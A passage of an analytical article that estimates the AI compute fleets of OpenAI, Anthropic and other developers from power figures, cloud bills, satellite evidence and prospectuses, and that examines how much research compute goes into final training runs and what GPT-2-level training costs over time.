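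The results are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases on peak 8-bit speed. On that scale, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

The power figures come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief financial officer. It gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. The text doesn't define these figures further, but OpenAI's chart of the same numbers labels them as capacity at the end of each year.

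The estimated chip count depends heavily on whether OpenAI meant IT power or total power. IT power is the most that the servers, storage and network equipment can draw. Total power also includes cooling and losses in power conversion, and Epoch AI assumes it is 1.1 to 1.7 times the IT power. Epoch gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power, because the tech industry usually quotes that figure and because total power would imply a "surprisingly low" fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the fleet is that small only if the ratio is near 1.7. At 1.37, the middle of the range, it would be about 1.27 million.

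The model also allows 50 megawatts (MW) either way for rounding and raises the total by 4% in case OpenAI's figure is a little low. The median is 1,950 MW of IT power.

Next, the estimator has to guess which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia GPUs in 2025 on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time. It divides the added power among chip types by their share of the total power drawn by the chips Nvidia sold, not their share of units. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the first would get 60 of every 100 MW.

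Timing affects this step because chips take a while to install. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024, and OpenAI added 1.3 of its 1.9 GW during 2025. With a longer delay, more of that 1.3 GW would consist of the older Hopper chips, which do less work per watt:

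| | H100 or H200 (Hopper) | GB200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per GPU | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With 14% added for other IT equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| H100-equivalents per GPU | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 690 | 1,210 |

A simplified version of the mix has 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU, which gives 945 H100-equivalents per MW, or 1.84 million for 1,950 MW. The full model also includes older A100s and gives 1.74 million. The number of physical GPUs is only a little over a million, because each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

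To get an error range, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed ranges. The middle 90% of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. This range extends further below the central estimate than above it, mainly because of the one-in-ten chance that OpenAI meant total power. It is still narrow compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its most confident estimates of training compute.

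The estimate probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise the estimate by up to about 25%. OpenAI couldn't have moved these chips to research, so leaving them out is reasonable when estimating how much the company could train.

### The same fleet from the cloud bill

According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 bill by the 8,760 hours in a year and by $2 per H100-hour gives 930,000 H100-equivalents. But this is an average over a year in which the fleet more than tripled, while the power figure is for the end of the year, so the estimator has to estimate OpenAI's spending rate in late December.

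If spending grew at a constant rate across the two years, OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a similar interpolation and divides by the prices customers were paying for GPU time:

| Estimate (90% interval) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From power | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5 times |
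| From cloud spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 3.2 times |

The two medians differ by 6% for 2025. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher, so the two methods give quite different growth rates.

The gap may come from the price OpenAI paid per chip. At $10.2 billion a year, the spending estimate of 506,000 H100-equivalents implies $2.30 per chip-hour, and the power estimate of 384,000 implies $3.03. Epoch AI notes that one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under long contracts, the power estimate would be about right and the spending estimate too high. The bill may also include services other than chip time, and the spending rate at the end of 2024 would have been lower if spending grew faster late in 2025. Rounding explains some of the rest, since 0.6 GW could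 be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it requires fewer assumptions, and I see no reason in these numbers to prefer the other.

The close match for 2025 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two methods are not fully independent. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives agreement with the spending estimate as one reason for reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power, so the spending estimate helped select the interpretation that now agrees with it. It couldn't have ruled out the other interpretation, because 1.27 million is also well inside its interval. With intervals this wide, the medians are within 6% of each other partly by luck. But the spending evidence is good enough to rule out a large error, such as a fleet of 500,000 or 4 million.

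OpenAI's accounts offer a rough check on its cloud bill. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an audited OpenAI statement for 2025, obtained by the press, that lists $34 billion in costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. That is about $17 billion, though OpenAI also had other suppliers, and some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been for compute.

### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

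The power figure for Anthropic comes from its main competitor. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which compared its own 1.9 GW with an estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic in 2025. The memo claimed that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI was arguing for its own lead, so it had a reason to choose a low number for Anthropic. When reporters asked Anthropic about the memo, it pointed them to a new deal for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's IPO prospectus of October 2026 can't be used to check the estimate, because it gives neither gigawatts nor the shares of different chips (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

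Epoch AI uses the 1.4 GW but allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a median of 1,377 MW. Nvidia's sales mix can't be applied to the whole fleet, because Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of the power, and that it delivers 754 H100-equivalents per MW. It treats the Nvidia and Google chips as one group with 977 per MW, since their efficiency is similar:

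1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on the number of gigawatts. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's announced deals that the company had 2 GW at the start of 2026. At the same efficiency, that would be 1.73 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had. But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more than Anthropic, partly because it had raised about 50% more money.

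There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI works from The Information's reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year and by $1.95 per hour gives 209,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Anthropic's fleet therefore appears to have grown by a factor of 5.7 in 2025. Some of that apparent growth may come from the change of method, because the earlier estimate is based on spending and the later one on power.

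### Three-quarters of the power for two-fifths of the money

Anthropic's 1.4 GW of year-end capacity is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, but its $6.8 billion bill is only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. On these figures, Anthropic would have paid $4.9 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI $8.6 billion.

Timing explains part of this. A company that adds most of its chips late in the year ends it with a large fleet but a small annual bill. Tom's Hardware, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion annual total was measured the same way, two-thirds of the spending fell in the second half. Extrapolating that growth to the end of December gives a rate of about $12 billion a year, half of OpenAI's $24.4 billion. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent around $3 billion a quarter in early 2026. The annual total may also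 be slightly low. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) gives $7.3 billion, citing a leaked draft of the prospectus, but this would raise Anthropic's annual bill to only 45% of OpenAI's.

A lower price for Anthropic could account for the rest. At the year-end rates, Anthropic would have paid about $1.17 per H100-equivalent-hour for a fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI about $1.60 for 1.74 million. A 27% discount is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, which Amazon and Google design themselves to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price, its fleet would have been about 870,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

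Anthropic's bill also includes the chips that cloud providers use to sell its models, roughly a tenth of its total compute, while OpenAI's bill excludes such chips. This difference can't resolve the conflict, because removing those chips would reduce Anthropic's bill to about 38% of OpenAI's. The memo may also have compared total power for Anthropic with IT power for OpenAI. That would make 1.4 GW too high, whereas a competitor trying to make Anthropic look small would be expected to understate the figure. Late growth and cheaper chips are enough to explain the figures without such a mistake, but nobody outside the two companies can confirm the prices.

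Converting spending into chips has become riskier since then. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes they are Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which would make the price $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. An outsider who knew only the bill and assumed $1.60 an hour would have estimated almost 790,000 H100-equivalents.

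### Evidence from individual sites

Satellite images show when a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment go up, and permits for substations or generators indicate how much power the site can use. This evidence is valuable for estimating Anthropic's compute because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon supplies to Anthropic, includes a large campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were running there at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, they would draw 610 MW, and they have about as much computing power as 470,000 H100s.

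This gives something close to a minimum for Anthropic's fleet. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence that Anthropic uses it is weaker, and images can't show who rents the chips inside a building. Counting both sites, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium. The remaining 500,000 to 700,000 in its estimate would be rented Nvidia chips, TPUs and perhaps Trainium elsewhere, but Epoch AI has no comparable site count for these. Epoch AI also used the Indiana campus to help choose the 52% Trainium share, so the campus isn't a fully independent check on the model.

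SpaceX has disclosed which chips are in Colossus 1, built for xAI in Memphis, so estimators can use it to test the conversion from power to chips. It has 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 GB200s, equal to about 276,000 H100s. At the wattages in the table above, the servers would draw 310 MW, or 353 MW with the other IT equipment. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, relays a figure of "more than 300 megawatts" for the site, which is consistent with both results but too imprecise to show which calculation is better. He also says that SpaceX calculates the capacity it reports to investors by multiplying the number of GPUs by their power draw. This is another definition of a gigawatt of capacity, and an estimator who confuses the definitions can be off by tens of percent.

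Site evidence also helps establish when capacity starts running, since companies announce it long before then. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had secured more than 10 GW by April 2026, five times what it was using four months earlier. Anthropic's commitments are even harder to convert into chips because some of its contracts last 20 years, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). For the newer Colossus 2 site, by contrast, Epoch AI used a satellite-based model to estimate that only the first 110,000 GPUs were running in January 2026.

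The Indiana campus and the two Colossus sites are well documented, but together they had only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 6% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The approach works much less well for OpenAI because its chips were spread over more places. Its only operating Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was less powerful than Anthropic's Indiana campus.

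For Google and Meta, the hard part is working out who inside the company uses the chips. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents owned by Google, assumes that 69% were installed and running, and assigns 46% of those to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The rest serve cloud customers and products such as advertising. The 46% could be anything from 32 to 67%. Epoch AI calls its equivalent assumption for Meta "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'", and the intervals reflect this:

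| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Meaning of the gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's power estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's chips |
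| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Date when new chips started running |

The order of the first two could easily be the reverse, and Anthropic and Meta overlap almost as much.

### Why a fleet doesn't give the compute of a model

At 40% utilisation of its BF16 peak, a fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents performs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. In principle, it could match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in four and a half days. No developer uses its fleet this way, because most of the chips are used for other work and the fleet is spread across many data centres with limited connections between them.

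Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for serving users. A footnote adds that most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs. If OpenAI had 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and used between 5% and 30% of them for a 100-day final run at 40% utilisation, the model would have taken between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These percentages are only illustrative, but the resulting sixfold range is far wider than the uncertainty about the size of the fleet.

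Estimating OpenAI's total compute for 2025 requires the average size of its fleet over the year. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million, it averaged about 900,000. Multiplying the year-end fleet by 12 months would give nearly twice the compute OpenAI actually had available.

Meta has disclosed enough to compare its total chip fleet with a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned over 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased model Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, which is about a third of the cluster and less than 5% of the fleet.

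## MiniMax, Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic: how much research compute goes into the final run

A fleet serves users as well as researchers, so Meta's 5% doesn't show how researchers divide their own share of it. Financial accounts can help, because some companies report what they spend on research compute. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, did so in the prospectuses they had to publish when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. A prospectus describes a company's business and finances to potential investors.

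Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models the two companies had released. Their research total includes the final training runs themselves, along with experiments, the generation of synthetic data and the training of models that never came out. For OpenAI, they reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate:

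| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The research budgets for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their prospectuses. Neither company disclosed what its final training runs cost, so the share of each budget spent on them depends on estimates.

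### Pricing the final runs

Denain and Wu took each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed H800 GPUs, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and fine-tuning. This utilisation is lower than Epoch AI normally assumes because the H800 moves data more slowly than the H100. At the geometric midpoint of each range, 23% utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP of BF16 training costs $2.6 million.

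DeepSeek-V3 wasn't in the study, but its public GPU-hours can be used to test the formula. With Denain and Wu's peak for FP8 training, the formula gives 2.63 million GPU-hours of pre-training, and DeepSeek reported 2.66 million. The match is limited evidence for the formula, because the 23% utilisation it assumes is also the figure Epoch AI had calculated for V3. For BF16 models, the same 23% implies 227 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, while V3 reached 343 trillion on the same type of chip. If Z.ai had trained that fast, its final runs would have cost a third less, and their share would be about 8%.

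For FP8, Denain and Wu use the peak throughput of the H800's PCIe card, as Epoch AI did for V3. MiniMax-M2 is the only model in the sample trained in FP8, and using the SXM figure would lower its estimated cost by about a quarter.

They ran the calculation 50,000 times with random values for utilisation and price. The ranges above are the 10th and 90th percentiles of those draws. For a model whose FLOP are known exactly, the two ranges together give a 90% interval from about half to twice the central cost. Each round uses one price and one utilisation for all models, so errors don't average out across a company's releases. Sharing a price is reasonable because the companies rent in the same market. Utilisation can differ a lot between models, and drawing it separately for each one would have narrowed the intervals somewhat.

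### Matching spending to releases

Companies pay for a model's training before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period shifted one quarter later. They used models released in 2025 for MiniMax and from October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai.

The lag makes sense, but OpenAI's share depends on it almost entirely. GPT-4.5, at slightly below $500 million, probably accounts for most of the $480 million in the table. It came out in February 2025, so without the lag it would not count toward 2024, and the share would drop from 9.6% to perhaps a few percent. A single year's share therefore depends as much on when a company releases its models as on how it does research.

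Fast growth makes the choice of window matter even more. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3 times a year and Anthropic's at 4. At those rates, moving a one-year spending window one quarter later raises the budget by 32% for OpenAI and 41% for Anthropic.

The budget figures also conflict. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending, which cites the same prospectuses, lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu have $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in that quarter. If the nine-month figure is right and that quarter was as expensive as the others, the total is $189 million and MiniMax's share falls to 17%.

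The breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025 alone. That leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year, so spending would have risen more than fivefold. The two figures may cover different items. If Z.ai had spent $183 million in both halves, the final run's share would be 7%.

Z.ai's disclosed budget also covers only fees for outside computing services, not hardware the company owns. Including that hardware could only lower the final run's share further. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relies mainly on outside services, so the omission is probably small.

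### One video model

Most of MiniMax's lead over the other two companies comes from Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax didn't publish enough to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that this compute cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, although $18 million is 56% of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. This is a weak check because revenue also depends on prices and demand for video generation.

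Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4 to 23.5%), almost exactly the same as Z.ai's. But this calculation removes Hailuo only from the final runs and leaves its experiments in the research budget, so 12.2% is too low for MiniMax's other models. If Hailuo used 32.7% of the research budget, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be 18%.

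At the other extreme, a Hailuo run that cost $51 million would bring MiniMax's share to about 48%. It is therefore less certain for MiniMax than for the others that final runs take a minority of research compute. OpenAI's final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half of its research budget, and Z.ai's would have to cost four times the estimate to reach half of its own.

### Two ranges for reinforcement learning

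Denain and Wu give two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning. The main text has 5 to 20%, while the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail, has 1 to 10%. The middle of the first range is 10% and of the second 3.2%, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the second. How much this matters depends on how much of it a run contains:

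| Reinforcement learning as a share of the run's FLOP | Increase in the run's cost with the appendix range |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 79% |

The appendix range fits the available evidence better. DeepSeek's R1-Zero probably ran at 2–5% utilisation, which is at or below the bottom of the range in the main text. The difference between the two ranges hardly matters for the early models in the sample, which used little reinforcement learning, but for a 2026 model it could matter more than the price of a GPU-hour.

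All these percentages are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments generally use GPUs less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail and GPUs sit idle while researchers fix bugs or decide what to try next. If Z.ai's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 12.3% of the spending but 22% of the FLOP.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Denain and Wu hoped for better data once OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic went public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. The company discloses how much it spends on compute but not how much of that goes into training. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides that resource.

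Tom's Hardware estimated part of the division by subtraction:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Remainder |
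| Remainder as a share of compute | 51% | 66% | Calculated |

The 66% is a minimum because Tom's Hardware made both deductions as large as possible, using its highest estimate for free access and treating the entire cost of revenue as compute. Without the deduction for free access, the remainder would be 73%. The true figure is probably between the two, unless much of the cost of revenue went to something other than compute.

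The remainder also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which has become substantial, so it may cover more than the research compute of MiniMax or Z.ai did. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. If an engineer has Claude write code for a billing system, the compute it uses falls in the same remainder as a training run.

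The total also covers more than chips. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy among Anthropic's costs. The price of compute also varies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic said was significantly more expensive than its long contracts. Spending therefore rose faster than computing power.

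Although the press coverage gives few quarterly totals, the pieces are enough to calculate them. Compute cost 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). With revenue of $376 million and $11.56 billion, that makes $0.94 billion and $5.55 billion. The half-year totals then give the quarters next to them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) has $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which was 329% more than a year earlier. The full-year total for 2025, $7.33 billion, supplies the last missing quarter:

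| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.94 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.39 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $2.05 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.95 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.40 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.55 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 300% higher than a year before. The calculation did not use this figure but is consistent with it, since $5.55 billion is four times $1.39 billion.

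The series also shows that Denain and Wu's method would be very sensitive to the choice of spending window for a company growing this fast. Anthropic spent $14.0 billion in the four quarters to June 2026 and $21.8 billion in the four quarters to September. Even if the cost of its final runs were known exactly, moving the window by one quarter would change their share of spending by a factor of 1.6.

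### Were the press reports right?

The prospectus also makes it possible to check the press reports on Anthropic's 2025 spending, including the $6.8 billion cloud bill. In the United States, an outside auditor has to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, though not the half-year figures. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the 2025 totals from a draft:

| Anthropic in 2025 | Press reports | Prospectus | Error in press reports |
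|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | −2% |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Training | $4.1 billion | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | −23% |

The reports' compute figure was off by 7%, which is small next to the uncertainty about the price Anthropic paid per chip. Some of the error may come from infrastructure costs that the reports left out. The $2.5 billion that the press reported for 2024 also seems to have been about right, since Reuters describes the $7.33 billion as a threefold increase, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024.

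The estimate of total spending was much less accurate, but Epoch AI had to derive it by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to the revenue. Anthropic itself called that projection optimistic, and the projected loss was EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation and often other costs. The operating loss in the prospectus is $8.06 billion. Compute was 58% of Anthropic's spending, but the press figures would have given 70%.

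The press figure of $4.1 billion for training matters most here, but it can be checked against the accounts only indirectly. Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion on compute in the second half of 2025. If 51 to 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, as in the half-years before and after, Anthropic spent $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion on these uses in 2025 as a whole. The press figure is near the middle of this range, but it is unclear whether the people who supplied it counted research and internal use as training.

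Another leak also looks sound. In October 2025, the writer Ed Zitron claimed that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of the year, when its estimated revenue was $2.55 billion (OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025)). The prospectus gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the same months. Total compute spending was about $4.4 billion, so Amazon would have received 61% of it, which is plausible for a company that also rented from Google. But the Amazon figure remains unconfirmed.

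### From a research budget to one run

Suppose an outsider wants to know how much compute went into Anthropic's largest model of mid-2026 and has only the half-year accounts. The shares from the other three companies offer a way to estimate it:

1. Research compute was $5.93 billion to $6.57 billion, depending on the deduction for free access.
2. If final runs took 9.6 to 22.6% of that, as at the other companies, they cost $569 million to $1.48 billion altogether.
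3. Anthropic released several models in the months that followed, among them Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. If the largest run took between a quarter and three-quarters of the money, it cost $142 million to $1.1 billion.
4. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour and 30 to 50% utilisation of the BF16 peak, that buys between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
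| Research compute | $5.93 billion | $6.57 billion | 1.1 |
| All final runs | $569 million | $1.48 billion | 2.6 |
| Largest run | $142 million | $1.1 billion | 7.8 |
| Training compute of the largest run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 26 |

This is enough to conclude that the model was above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not to say whether it took more compute than Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess about how Anthropic divided its money among models adds more uncertainty than the final-run shares do, and better data on other companies' research budgets wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

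Even 26 is optimistic, because step 2 treats three rough estimates as the limits of what is possible, and such estimates can be far off. For example, applying the shares of MiniMax and Z.ai to OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 gives $615 million to $1.13 billion, which is 1.3 to 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic's share may also be lower than 9.6%. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cost $20 million to $50 million, in line with the company's remarks, and half of its $2.4 billion of compute in 2024 was for research, the two runs took 3 to 8% of that research compute. Smaller models would add a little. The final runs may be a smaller part of the research remainder in 2026 than in 2024, because the 2026 remainder includes so much internal use of Claude.

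OpenAI's research spending is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that is for research. If half is, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the same shares give $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion for all final runs.

### Can followers skip the experiments?

Much of a leading company's research compute goes into finding out what works. A competitor can learn some of this from published papers, rumours or the finished model, and can train on text that the model has written (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A competitor that had to do only the final runs would have needed about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute for 2024.

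Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern. They cite a claim by Anthropic, a competitor of MiniMax, that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu mention that its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

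They call the evidence inconclusive, and the checks above weaken it further. MiniMax stands out mainly because of a video model whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten, and OpenAI had no comparable model among its largest runs. The discrepancy in the budgets could explain part of the difference too. With only three companies, any pattern could also come from the timing of one large release.

A low share for the final run wouldn't prove that catching up is expensive either, because a follower can spend most of its research compute on many experiments that are each far smaller than the leader's. MiniMax and Z.ai were also growing, so part of their research spending was presumably for models released after the period. Distillation can also hide some of the cost of catching up, because fees for using a competitor's model may not appear under compute.

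The price of a final run is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million figure excluded earlier experiments. If its final run took the same share of research compute as those in Denain and Wu's study, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. MiniMax and Z.ai knew a great deal about what had worked elsewhere, but by these estimates they still spent about three-quarters or more of their research compute on work other than final runs.

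MiniMax's research budget was 35 times smaller than OpenAI's, and Z.ai's was 23 times smaller. These ratios don't measure how cheaply followers can catch up, because MiniMax and Z.ai spent less partly by using knowledge that others had paid for and partly by training smaller, less capable models.

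## GPT-2: what it costs to reach the same capability years later

A follower can also save by waiting. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a dense language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Karpathy has since trained models of about the same capability several times and published what each run cost. In January 2026 he needed three hours on eight rented H100s, for about $73. In the same post, which Willison (2026) quotes, he put OpenAI's original run at about $43,000:

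32 TPU v3 units × 168 hours × $8 per hour ≈ $43,000

Both figures are rental costs of a final training run, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, and they leave out the same things.

### Where the $43,000 comes from

The hardware and training time don't seem to come from any official OpenAI publication. *GPT-2 XL*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, lists 32 TPU v3 chips and 168 hours, and credits both figures to a Reddit comment by one of GPT-2's authors.

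In 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, sharemywin asked in *Ask HN* what it would cost to replicate the model. A reply quoted a tweet stating that OpenAI had used 256 of Google's Cloud TPU v3s, for a total of $2,048 an hour. It also quoted a Reddit comment that corrected the number to 32 and arrived at a "sticker-price" of $43,000 for a week. Using 256 units would have cost $344,000 for the same week.

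The figures of 256 cores and 32 TPUs probably describe the same machine. Tom's Hardware reported that a slice of 16 cores amounted to two TPUs, so 256 cores make 32 TPUs, each a rented unit containing four chips. Karpathy and Hugging Face both write "32 TPU v3 chips", and an estimator who took that literally would count only a quarter of the real computing power.

The number of cores is therefore fairly certain. A developer who replicated GPT-2 early on wrote in *Addendum* that he had used a 512-core slice for around a week, and that the slice was more powerful than OpenAI's machine. That is consistent with OpenAI using 256 cores, though he may have read the same Reddit comment. The duration is less certain, because "a week" is a round number from one informal remark. In 2024, Morales still described the training time as unknown in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for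 only $672*. A five-day run would have cost $31,000, and a ten-day run $61,000.

### From $672 to $40

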